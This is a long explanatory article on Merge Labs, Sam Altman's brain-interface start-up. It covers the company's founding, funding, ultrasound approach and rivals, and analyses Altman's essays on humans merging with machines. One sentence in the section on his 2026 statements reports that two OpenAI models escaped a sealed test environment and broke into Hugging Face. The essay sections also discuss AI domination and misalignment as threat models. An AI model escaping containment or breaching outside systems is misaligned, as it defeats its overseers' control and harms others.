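# Merge Labs and the move of AI company leaders into brain-computer interfaces

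## What Merge Labs is and how it came about

Merge Labs is a research company in San Francisco that develops brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a computer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded it with two executives from another of his ventures and three neurotechnology researchers. It came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others, as Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reported. Its best-known competitor is Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company. Merge has no product on the market, and its founders describe plans that span decades.

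### The basic terms

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, records brain activity as signals a computer can use (reading), changes brain activity by sending signals into the brain (writing), or does both. Neuralink's implants are a familiar example of reading. A robot places a chip in a paralysed person's brain, electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software translates the pattern into commands that move a cursor or robot arm. An implant's position limits what it can do. *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Core Memory's interview with Merge's founders, explains that an implant for moving a cursor goes into the motor cortex, while one for restoring speech goes into the brain's speech centre. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer and one of the founders, told the interviewer that ultrasound could potentially write as well as read, and that other researchers are already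 working on this.

Bandwidth is the amount of information that passes between brain and machine per second. It is measured in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A person who can pick any one of 32 equally likely symbols each second, without mistakes, sends 5 bits per second, because five yes-or-no choices single out one symbol among 32. Merge promises both high bandwidth and contact with many more neurons than existing devices reach. A device could reach far more neurons without a matching rise in bandwidth, because a thousand neurons that always fire in step carry little more information than one.

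The most invasive BCIs place electrodes in brain tissue. Devices under the skull but outside the tissue are less invasive, and devices worn on the head require no surgery. Electrodes give the cleanest signal when they sit right beside the neurons, but they can damage the tissue and cause scarring that weakens the signal over time. Observer described Merge as aiming for a BCI without invasive surgery, but in the same article the company stated a narrower goal of avoiding implants into brain tissue. According to Core Memory, a first device might rest on the dura, the membrane that surrounds the brain, and an external one might follow some day. A device on the dura would still require surgery because it sits beneath the skull.

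"The merge" is Silicon Valley's name for humans and machine intelligence joining. Many people who use the phrase have implants in mind. Gizmodo traced the company's name to a 2017 blog post in which Altman used the term more loosely, counting people's dependence on phones and social media as an early stage of the merge. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. A brain interface is a channel between a person and a machine, and much of the disagreement about Merge is over whether improving that channel would help with alignment.

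### How the founders came together

Altman's interest in BCIs predates Merge Labs. Core Memory's interviewer had heard him talk for at least three years about pursuing one that would work from outside the head. Altman knew Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig through Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin), which scans people's eyes to give them digital proof that they are human. Blania is the company's chief executive, and Herbig leads product and engineering. Blania told Core Memory that as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, got closer, he came to think a brain device was "equally important as AGI itself". The three men consulted BCI specialists and neuroscientists and concluded that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted.

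The researchers had a longer history with the technology. Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech developed ways to image and control cells deep inside the body without light, many of them based on ultrasound. Much of the early technology that Merge is pursuing began there. Sumner Norman was a postdoctoral scholar at Caltech and, with Whitney Griggs, first author of a study in *Nature Neuroscience* in which an ultrasound interface decoded intended movements. Caltech reported that the interface, unlike others, did not need daily recalibration. By the time the study appeared, Norman had moved to Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit he had founded with Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman.

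Forest matters to the chronology because news accounts easily attribute its work to Merge. Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* dates Forest's founding to 2023 and lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Griffin Catalyst, the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation and James Fickel as supporters. Convergent Research, Forest's parent body, pioneered the "focused research organization", which a 2024 announcement on Business Wire describes as a new kind of nonprofit start-up that builds scientific tools and datasets. Forest set out to sense and alter activity across the whole brain without damaging neurons, and planned to share its tools with neuroscientists and doctors. For hardware, it turned to Butterfly Network, a listed American company that puts ultrasound imaging on a semiconductor chip. In October 2023 Butterfly announced a five-year agreement with Forest to develop an implanted whole-brain interface.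 The agreement included $20 million in milestone payments to Butterfly, and further revenue for each unit sold if a product reached the market.

As the work advanced, Norman began to think about a company that could take the technology beyond a research organisation. Around September 2024, Core Memory's interviewer put him in touch with Altman. The interview is therefore a first-hand account of how the two groups met, but the interviewer helped bring them together and plainly admires them.

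### The August 2025 report

The venture became public in August 2025, when the *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Altman was preparing to co-found a BCI company called Merge Labs with Blania. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to invest in Merge Labs for brain-computer interfaces*, the sources said that the company wanted to raise $250 million at a valuation of $850 million and that Altman would have no operational role. Citing the same report, Gao and Wang write in *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink* that Altman did not expect to invest his own money.

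Articles based on the *Financial Times* report differed on how much of the money would come from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI and Sam Altman are reportedly creating a startup rival* said OpenAI's ventures team would supply most of it. Gao and Wang wrote that up to $250 million, which would have been the entire round, was likely to come from OpenAI's venture arm. The articles probably differ because they paraphrased the report loosely, and since they all relied on it, they don't independently confirm it.

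*Sam Altman, OpenAI will reportedly back a startup* (Bort, 2025) quoted TechCrunch's own source, a person familiar with the deal, who said that talks were at an early stage, that OpenAI had not committed itself and that the terms could change. Some outlets blurred this caution. The American Bazaar opened its story by saying that OpenAI and Altman planned to invest, and only then mentioned that OpenAI had made no commitment. In August 2025, there was evidence of a proposed company with a fundraising target, but not yet of an OpenAI investment.

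### From Shapiro's recruitment to the launch

In October 2025 The Verge reported that Altman had recruited Shapiro. Buntz (2025), in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, took this as a sign that the company was moving towards ultrasound and away from implants that require opening the skull. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI rivals Elon Musk's Neuralink with planned brain computer interface* drew a similar conclusion from Shapiro's earlier research on sound waves and magnetic fields, while conceding that little was known about the project. Both articles were inferring a product from one scientist's career, but when the founders spoke on the record in January, they did name ultrasound as their first line of research.

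WIRED reported on 19 December 2025 that Merge would spin out of Forest Neurotech, according to the news digest in Simplify's *Merge Labs*, a page on a job board. An industry newsletter, *Neurotech Notables #46* (2026), likewise dates WIRED's article to the month before the launch. Norman and Aflalo founded both organisations, but the corporate connection is less clear. In January, Observer still wrote "reportedly" when it called Merge a spin-off, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor Core Memory's interview calls it one. The shared founders also do not establish whether Merge took over patents, equipment or contracts from the nonprofit.

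On 15 January 2026 Merge Labs announced its plans and OpenAI confirmed its involvement. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) states that OpenAI is taking part in the seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to investors. OpenAI also promises to work with Merge on tools including "scientific foundation models", which are large AI models trained on scientific data that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Merge's engineers would use these tools in biology, neuroscience and device design. OpenAI also expects the interface itself to use AI, which would have to infer a person's intent from limited and noisy signals.

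The post names all six founders, including Altman "in a personal capacity", which separates his role at Merge from his job at OpenAI. It does not say whether he bought shares, so the August claim that he would not invest personally still depends on unnamed sources. Observer reports that all six founders sit on the board, which gives Altman a formal role in governing the company even if he has no daily duties there. He was the only founder absent when Core Memory visited the new headquarters.

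Core Memory divides the founders into a business side and a scientific side. Altman, Blania and Herbig bring experience of building and financing technology companies. Shapiro contributes the molecular work, particularly proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Norman and Aflalo bring their research on brain interfaces and what they learned at Forest about building ultrasound devices for patients. Shapiro says people who developed some of the underlying advances have also joined as employees.

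The $252 million is the size of the whole round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*, which cites Bloomberg and adds that the size of OpenAI's share is unknown. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI invested the most, if Simplify's digest is accurate, but Outlook Business' *What Is Merge Labs?* cites TechCrunch as saying only that OpenAI was among the largest contributors. In either case, other investors also contributed.

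Merge did not disclose a valuation at the launch, so the valuation is less well supported than the sum raised. TechInformed attributes the figure of about $850 million to Bloomberg and TechCrunch, and it matches the target that the *Financial Times* had reported five months earlier. The investors in the round together bought about 30 percent of the company if that figure includes the new money, or about 23 percent if it doesn't.

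Either way, the valuation was high for a company at this stage. Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through blood vessels and which already works with patients, had raised $200 million the previous November at a valuation of nearly $1 billion. Neuralink was valued at $9 billion after raising $650 million in June 2025. Merge had a research programme, and according to Core Memory, most of the technologies involved did not yet exist in a form suitable for a mainstream medical device. Investors were enthusiastic about other companies too, and *Neurotech Notables #46* lists a $280 million round for the Chinese company BrainCo alongside Merge's.

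### The record since the launch

Merge has grown, but it is unclear by how much. Core Memory found a couple of dozen employees at the launch, and Observer counted nearly 20 open positions, including ones for computational neuroscientists, immunology experts and machine learning researchers. By June 2026, Built In Toronto's *Merge Labs* listed 32 employees. Simplify puts the company in the 51 to 200 employee range and lists 30 vacancies. Job boards often rely on estimates, so the difference between 32 and 51 may reflect their methods more than Merge's hiring. The company's hiring page describes a "small, dense team", and applicants meet the founders in the last round of interviews.

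One job advertised by Merge Labs involves automating laboratory research in molecular engineering, synthetic biology and neuroscience, with software agents that run parts of the workflow under safeguards. This fits the company's statement on its hiring page that it is developing interfaces that connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". In its overview, Simplify instead describes the product as a neural implant that competes on data throughput, which is closer to Neuralink than to anything Merge has announced.

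The clearest commercial step came on 1 September 2026, when Butterfly Network (2026) announced a partnership with Merge to advance ultrasound-based brain interfaces. According to a digest on Simplify of a Yahoo Finance article published two days later, Butterfly becomes Merge's exclusive supplier of ultrasound chips for several years, in return for upfront payments, milestone payments, purchase commitments, access fees and possible royalties. The companies disclosed no amounts. The $20 million sometimes mentioned in this context comes from Butterfly's 2023 agreement with Forest.

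Merge has to get its ultrasound chips from Butterfly, but Butterfly may license the same technology to others, and within weeks it did. In October 2026 Butterfly Network announced a research and development agreement with Bridge Neurotech, a new rival to Merge led by Will Biederman, the third of Forest's founders. Like Merge, Bridge is pursuing a version of Forest's idea, but it wants to image and decode brain activity through the intact skull, without surgery or any other modification of the body, such as the proteins Merge plans to add to neurons. Bridge is already enrolling volunteers in California for its first human study.

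Merge had published no human data by May 2026, according to *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, a page on the anonymous online tracker BCI Intel. The page classed the device as preclinical, meaning not yet tested in people. The tracker is a weak source on its own, but its entry agrees with what the founders said in January, when medical trials were still being planned.

Forest ran the patient studies that articles about Merge sometimes mention. It used ultrasound chips to image patients' brains, and much of the work focused on mental health disorders. Forest also has a safety study at a National Health Service trust in London. BCI Intel reports that the study began in March 2025 with £6.5 million from ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, and that it is planned to include 30 patients over three and a half years. The participants either lack part of the skull after an earlier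 operation or are undergoing brain surgery while awake, so the researchers can place the device without opening a healthy person's head. The results would bear on Merge's prospects because the two organisations share a basic technique, but the study does not use a Merge device or test the proteins that are supposed to set Merge's approach apart.

Forest continued to exist after its founders started Merge. Convergent Research still listed it as Forest Neurotech in January 2026. It may have later changed its name to Arbor Neuroscience, but this is unconfirmed.

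## What Altman has written and said about merging

Altman wrote about a merge of humans and machines ten years before he helped found Merge Labs. He described it in a few short blog posts and some remarks to journalists, which news coverage of the company often paraphrased loosely.

### Statements from 2015 and 2016

In *Machine Intelligence*, a pair of blog posts from before OpenAI's founding, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He considered indifference the most likely danger. A machine pursuing its own goal might take resources that people need, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm.

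In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate by monitoring progress, requiring safeguards during development, restricting what the first superhuman machine could do, and funding safety research. His last request was for a longer-term framework for living alongside such machines. He wrote that the most optimistic version seemed to be some form of "the human/machine merge", but that nobody had to work that out yet.

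Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article from 2026, quotes Altman's 2016 interview with *The New Yorker*. He said that the merge had begun and that "any version without a merge will have conflict", in which either people enslave the AI or the AI enslaves them. He also said that humans needed to "level up". He called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. According to Truthdig, he signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a start-up that would digitise his brain after his death.

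### The argument of "The Merge"

Altman discusses merging most fully in *The Merge*, an essay he wrote for Medium and copied to his own blog. The essay had appeared by 7 December 2017, when Hudson (2017) replied to it in *We're not in the merge*.

Altman starts from the claim that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics rule them out. He therefore expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive, unless humanity destroys itself first. He thinks people who doubt this overrate human intelligence. He suggests it may be only slightly above that of other animals on a continuum, and that a superhuman AI might see the gap between humans and bonobos as trivial.

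Altman then argues that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, in this case dominance on Earth and beyond. He concludes that everyone should want "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being, which makes a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Musk has defended Neuralink on similar grounds. Altman thinks it would be worse for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main software.

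Altman's argument depends on two premises he does not defend. The first is that AI systems will want to dominate. His 2015 posts described a different danger, a machine that wants nothing from people and harms them because they are in its way. Ending a rivalry would not obviously help against that machine. The second is that merging would turn rivals into a team. Altman hopes for "one team" but does not explain how an electrode in someone's brain would make an AI care about that person. Hudson remarked that the idea assumes the machines will want to bring people along.

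Altman expects all this sooner than most people do, because computing hardware and the number of capable people working on AI are both growing exponentially. "Double exponential functions get away from you fast," he writes. But the two trends he names combine into an ordinary exponential. If computing power and the workforce each double every two years, their product doubles every year. In a double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, which would take some kind of feedback. Altman mentions one earlier in the essay, where AI running on better computers works out how to build even better chips. His expectation of runaway speed depends more on this feedback than on the hardware and hiring trends.

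Altman ends the essay by calling for the whole world to take the subject more seriously, because the merge will require worldwide coordination, which is slow. He does not propose an institution or treaty, though in 2015 he had asked for a new American agency and for similar rules in every country.

### What counts as merging

In 2017, Altman defined the merge very broadly. He wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He also believed the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones already directed what people did, social media feeds how they felt, and search engines what they thought. He argued that people and AI were already evolving together, because the systems change their users and the users then improve the systems.

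This definition is so broad that it counts both a person who checks a phone all day and a patient with an implant as partly merged. The claim that the merge has begun is therefore easy to support, but it implies almost nothing about brain interfaces.

Altman also treats "the merge" as a newer name for the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence begins to outrun human control or prediction. He suggests that people dropped the older word because the prospect had become uncomfortably real, and perhaps because "singularity" implies a single moment, while the process now looks gradual. Hudson objected that these are different ideas. The singularity was traditionally a claim about machines improving so fast that forecasting becomes pointless, whereas Altman's merge is about what happens to human intelligence. The distinction matters for reading Altman's later statements because he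 kept using both words.

Another difficulty is that the merge Altman describes as already under way is mostly bad for people. He writes that he became "extremely addicted to the internet" and still finds it very hard to resist the algorithms. In a footnote he predicts that "attention hacking" will be this generation's sugar epidemic, and says he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be. If this is an early merge, merging cannot be good in itself. Altman seems to accept this when he says people must work out "what a successful merge looks like". The best case is therefore a particular kind of merge that he cannot yet describe.

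### "The Gentle Singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman writes that humanity is "past the event horizon", a reference to the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. Most of the essay is about AI as a source of scientific and economic growth. He reports that scientists already say they are two or three times more productive than before AI. AI also helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and robots may one day build more robots. As data centre construction becomes automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity.

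Brain interfaces appear in a single passage, where Altman imagines what people will have discovered by 2035. He writes that researchers may go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next, or from a breakthrough in materials science to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" a year later. The examples illustrate how fast research might move, and he does not treat brain interfaces as more important than the others. He thinks many people will choose to live much as they do now, while at least some will probably decide to "plug in". Soon afterwards he adds that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

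This essay does not mention the conflict between two species. In a passage about jobs, Altman describes it as an advantage that people are "hard-wired" to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. He means that people will keep finding work that matters to one another, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the 2017 ideal of a single team in which everyone cares about everyone else, if the team is supposed to include machines.

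Altman then writes that the best path "might be" to first solve the alignment problem, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. He trusts society to adapt and learn from its mistakes, and he wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society sets. Neither step includes brain interfaces. They might be one of the things people do with superintelligence, but he does not present them as a way of making it safe.

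Altman's definition of alignment requires a robust guarantee that AI systems will "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". An AI that followed every instruction from its user could fail this test, because the user might want something that would harm other people or that the user would later regret. Altman recognises that "collectively" leaves a political question open, and he asks the world to start discussing, as soon as possible, what the broad limits should be and how to define collective alignment.

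### Social media feeds in the two essays

In 2025, Altman used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI. He wrote that the algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences and keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. Eight years earlier, he had cited feeds as part of his evidence that the merge had begun.

Both essays describe the same harm. In a 2017 footnote, Altman misses his old attention span while chasing likes and outrage, a personal example of the conflict between short-term and long-term preferences that he described more abstractly in 2025. But the essays' two labels for feeds imply different remedies. If a feed is an early stage of the merge, people need to find a better way of joining with machines. If it is a misaligned AI, they need to change what the system aims at, and a closer connection to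 it could make the harm worse.

In his 2017 essay, Altman wrote that the algorithms "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", though by methods no human could figure out. A feed that maximises scrolling does what the company built it to do. It counts as misaligned under his 2025 definition because the company's target differs from what people want in the long run. Alignment in this sense therefore depends on what companies choose to build as well as on whether engineers can make a system follow its instructions.

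Altman applied the same reasoning to chatbots two months after the second essay. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he told reporters that AI companies with few users would be tempted to build for engagement, which he called "bad, really bad". He said OpenAI would not do it.

### The August 2025 dinner

Altman made those comments at a dinner in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, the same week as the *Financial Times* report on Merge Labs. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes ten reporters at a noisy restaurant with Altman and other OpenAI executives. The conversation was on the record, but the writer's phone didn't pick up some of it clearly, so he used handwritten notes as a backup and kept his quotations short. The published accounts of Altman's comments on brain interfaces are also brief.

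Alex Heath, who was also there, gave the fullest account in Sources' *Altman taps leading researcher for BCI startup Merge Labs*. Altman said he would "definitely not" sew something to his brain. Heath spelled the verb "sow", which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* (2025) corrected without comment. Heath paraphrased the explanation that such a device would kill neurons, as Neuralink's does, so the wording may not be Altman's. Altman wanted to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and he added, "Maybe I want read-only." Axios independently reported the ChatGPT remark and his comment that neural interfaces are "a cool idea".

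This ambition is more modest than the one in Altman's 2017 essay, "The Merge". A read-only device would send a person's thoughts to ChatGPT, but the answer would have to come back through a screen or a speaker. The person would not have to type or speak, and the device would not change anything in the brain. In the essay, influence mostly ran the other way, from algorithms to people's moods and opinions. The remark also fits poorly with reports about the company at the time. Farahany (2025), in *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain*, cited reports of an implanted ultrasound device that would "detect and modulate activity" in genetically modified brain cells, which means it would write to the brain as well as read from it. Altman said only "maybe", and he was describing what he would want for himself, so his comment is weak evidence about Merge's plans.

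Altman objected to a kind of device, not to the field. Levingston, Hammond and Fontanella-Khan (2025) note in *OpenAI, cofounder Sam Altman to take on Neuralink with new startup*, their *Financial Times* report on Merge, that he had earlier invested in Neuralink.

Accounts of the dinner differ on how far the Merge deal had gone. Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that Altman confirmed OpenAI was funding a brain-interface project. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* is better evidence because it quotes him directly: "We have not done that deal yet; I would like us to."

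Much of the evening was about people's attachment to chatbots, the other route to a merge that Altman had named in 2017. OpenAI had just replaced an older model, GPT-4o, and some users were grieving. Roytburg reported that one wrote on Reddit of losing an only friend overnight. Altman said that "way under" 1 percent of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so even a tenth of 1 percent would be 700,000 people. When reporters asked whether he had felt any grief himself, he said he had "not an ounce of that", according to Platformer. Altman had presented close friendship with a chatbot in 2017 as a form that humanity's best case might take. By 2025 such friendships were common enough to cause a public outcry, and he discussed the intense ones as a risk to users in fragile mental states. He still wanted the product to feel personal, but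 in the published accounts he did not connect attachment to chatbots with merging.

### Statements since the launch of Merge Labs

When OpenAI confirmed its investment in January 2026, it explained its interest in terms similar to Altman's at the dinner, calling brain interfaces a "natural, human-centered way" for anyone to interact with AI. It also repeated Merge's mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", which is closer to the language of the 2017 essay. These company statements do not establish what Altman himself thinks.

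Altman gave *The New Yorker* another interview in 2026, this time with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. He said that winning, for him, would mean that "people crazy uplevel" and a science-fiction future comes true for everyone. Truthdig interprets this as a wish for everybody to become a digital mind. Altman did say in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, but "uplevel" could equally refer to implants, genetic enhancement or people with very capable software. The remark shows that he still hopes for a large change in human abilities, but not how it would come about.

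Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026 (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). He said he had been waiting for it all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

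Altman's remark was about AI, not brain interfaces. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) explains the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. By that definition, the remark is a bolder version of what he wrote a year earlier, that the takeoff had started. He added, "This is the moment," according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both of his essays describe a gradual process, so "moment" is an odd word for it, but he was speaking and may not have chosen the word carefully. The claim also doesn't establish how far the merge has gone. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term "singularity", expected AI to match humans around 2029 and to merge with them only around 2045.

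### How the press paraphrased the essays

The most common error is to attribute the 2025 date to Altman himself. In 2017, he wrote that other people in Silicon Valley were guessing when humans would merge with machines, or when AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass them, and that "most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075". He thought the merge had already begun. Levingston and colleagues wrote that he had speculated that the merge "could come as soon as 2025". Their paraphrase has some basis, since he added that things would probably happen sooner than most people think, but he predicted no year himself.

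As the story spread, Wccftech's *Sam Altman's new startup aims to merge human minds and machines* claimed Altman had suggested that the merger would happen "sometime by 2025". This turned the earliest guess in a fifty-year range into a deadline and attributed it to Altman. In Sources, Heath also called the passage a prediction by Altman, but he quoted the sentence about guesses, so his readers could judge for themselves.

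Levingston and colleagues also reported that Altman's 2025 essay suggested we "could soon have" high-bandwidth brain interfaces. In the essay, he gave them as one example of what would "maybe" exist by 2035. That difference in timing is considerable for a company that was then seeking investors.

Other articles changed what Altman meant by the merge. Engadget called it "the moment human brains and computers come together", and the *Financial Times* used similar words, although Altman had written that it would be gradual and hard to notice. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Reportedly Launch Rival Brain-Chip Startup to Compete With Musk’s Neuralink* said he predicts that brain implants will lead to merging, which leaves out the chatbots and phones. eWeek wrote that he had predicted humans and machines would "eventually" combine, but then quoted him saying it had already started. These changes all make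 the essay sound more like a plan for a brain-interface company than it was.

### Whether his view changed

On one reading, Altman changed his mind about why merging matters. In 2016 he said that every future without a merge would involve conflict, and in 2017 that a merge was probably the best humanity could hope for. By 2025 he was putting alignment first. He described merging as something that happens slowly in the background, and he expected many people to choose not to plug in, without suffering for it. He would be unlikely to expect so many people to live much as before if he still believed that two species were heading for a fight over dominance. His comments at the dinner also support this reading, because wanting to consult ChatGPT without typing has nothing to do with preventing a war between species.

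The other reading is that he kept the idea and changed the emphasis. In 2025 he still used the phrase "the merge" and still described it as gradual. His hope in 2026 that people will "uplevel" echoes his statement ten years earlier that humans need to level up, and his 2025 appeal for a conversation about collective alignment resembles his 2017 call for worldwide coordination. He also co-founded a company called Merge Labs, a name he would be unlikely to choose if he had given up the idea. Whatever he believes, he has good reason not to dwell on enslavement in public, because he runs a company that sells AI to hundreds of millions of people. The Nation (2026) takes this view, and treats his 2025 claim that "the takeoff has started" as a restatement of "the merge has begun". That comparison is weak, because the takeoff is about progress in AI, and the merge is about people joining with it.

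If the 2025 plan worked, solving alignment would remove Altman's original reason for merging. His 2017 argument requires an AI that wants something for itself and competes with people to get it. An aligned AI, as he defines it, would act towards what people collectively want, so it would not be a rival. The remaining reasons for merging would be convenience and the wish to become more capable, which are also the ones he has given since 2025. He does not suggest in the later essay that merging could serve as a fallback if alignment fails.

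This suggests that Altman still has the ambition of merging, but for a different purpose. The change may be smaller than it appears from the two essays, because in 2015 he had already listed safety research and merging under separate headings and left merging for later. His position in 2025 is closer to that list than to "The Merge", so his statements of 2016 and 2017 may be the exception. It is unclear whether he still accepts the argument about conflict. He neither repeats nor withdraws it in "The Gentle Singularity", and published accounts of his remarks at the dinner and on the podcast do not mention it.

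## The view that a brain interface lets people make better use of AI

When Merge Labs launched, the company and OpenAI justified it with much the same reasons Altman has given since 2025, convenience and greater ability. OpenAI began its announcement by claiming that, throughout the history of computing, technology has become more powerful and useful whenever people have gained "a more direct way to express intent".

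OpenAI gave no examples, but the history of computing offers several. Early users of personal computers typed a command to open a file. With a mouse they could point at the file, and with a touchscreen they could tap it. Chatbots let people ask for things in ordinary language. Each change reduced the work of putting a request into a form the computer could process, and a brain interface would also remove the need to type or speak.

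This history supports the case for directness better than the case for bandwidth. The mouse succeeded because pointing at a file is easier than remembering its name, not because it carried more information than the keyboard. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse reached about 5 to 6 bits per second, roughly half the usual estimate for a fast typist, though pointing and typing are hard to compare exactly.

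### The founders' case

Merge's stated mission is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". According to *Merge Labs: $252 Million Raised* (Chowdhry, 2026), the company argued in its launch announcement that human experience arises from billions of active neurons, so a device that reached neurons on that scale could do many things. Of the uses it listed, only helping people create alongside advanced AI has much to do with AI. The others are restoring lost abilities, supporting healthier brain states and deepening the connection between people.

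Blania told Core Memory that people will have to find ways to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and understand things better. He ranks a brain device alongside AGI because "it makes this technology meaningful to us".

His argument gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose a person spends 10 minutes explaining a task, and an AI then takes 60 minutes to do it. An interface that halves the explaining time saves 5 minutes out of 70, or 7 percent. If a better AI does the work in 1 minute, the same interface saves 5 minutes out of 11, or 45 percent. With fast enough AI, nearly all the delay comes from people deciding what they want, expressing it and taking in the result.

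Merge plans to begin with medical trials. Norman told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum" and that technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones for people who want them. He also thinks an interface has to reach the whole brain, because the brain handles everything a person perceives and does.

The hardware may well develop along such a continuum, but the benefit depends on what a person can already do. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI in medical brain interfaces, notes that people with locked-in syndrome often manage only a few words per minute with eye-tracking or a letter board. A device that decodes 60 words per minute would transform their lives, but a healthy person can already dictate at 160.

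In their launch texts, neither Merge nor OpenAI presents the device as protection against dangerous AI, though readers who know Altman's 2017 essay may expect that argument. Merge promises technology that is "safe, privacy preserving, accessible, and beneficial to users and society", but this promise is about the product. Chowdhry found no specific governance structures or technical safeguards in the announcement. OpenAI uses the word "safe" once, to describe Merge's approach to interfaces, and does not mention alignment or superintelligence.

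### How AI would read a noisy signal

The AI that OpenAI expects to infer intent from noisy signals would also have to adapt to each user. A common way to infer intent combines two estimates. One is how well the recorded brain activity fits each possible sentence. The other is how likely the person was to produce that sentence in the first place, which a language model can supply. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

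P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

Suppose the brain signal fits "bear" twice as well as "beer", but the person's previous words were "I'd like a cold". A language model might rate "beer" a thousand times more likely than "bear" to come next. Multiplying the two estimates gives odds of 500 to 1 in favour of "beer", so the system prints "beer" even though the signal fits "bear" better.

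*Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes an existing use of this method, in which Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of continuous language from brain scans. They paired a language model with a second model that predicted each person's brain response. The decoder needed extensive training on each participant and worked poorly on anyone else, which is why adapting to individuals matters. It also failed when participants deliberately thought about something else.

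*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) compares the process to satellite navigation in a city, where the raw signal is too noisy to locate a car, but a map and a planned route narrow down where it can be. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain recordings taken from outside the head into text. Conduit is not connected with Merge.

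AI would also help in the laboratory, but OpenAI has not explained what its promised scientific foundation models would do. Protein design is a plausible use, because Merge's approach depends on new proteins. Any benefit to users would come indirectly, through a better device.

### The objection that thinking is slow

A faster channel is of little use if people have nothing more to send through it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. They base this on how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

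Their main example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries much less information than the five or more bits that a keyboard's dozens of keys could encode. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated about one bit per character, which puts the typist at about 10 bits per second. Meister explained the same result to The Transmitter by saying that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

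Slow fingers could explain this figure, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second, with almost no movement. Solving the cube took him somewhat longer than studying it, but studying should have been far quicker if hands were the main constraint.

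Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
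| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

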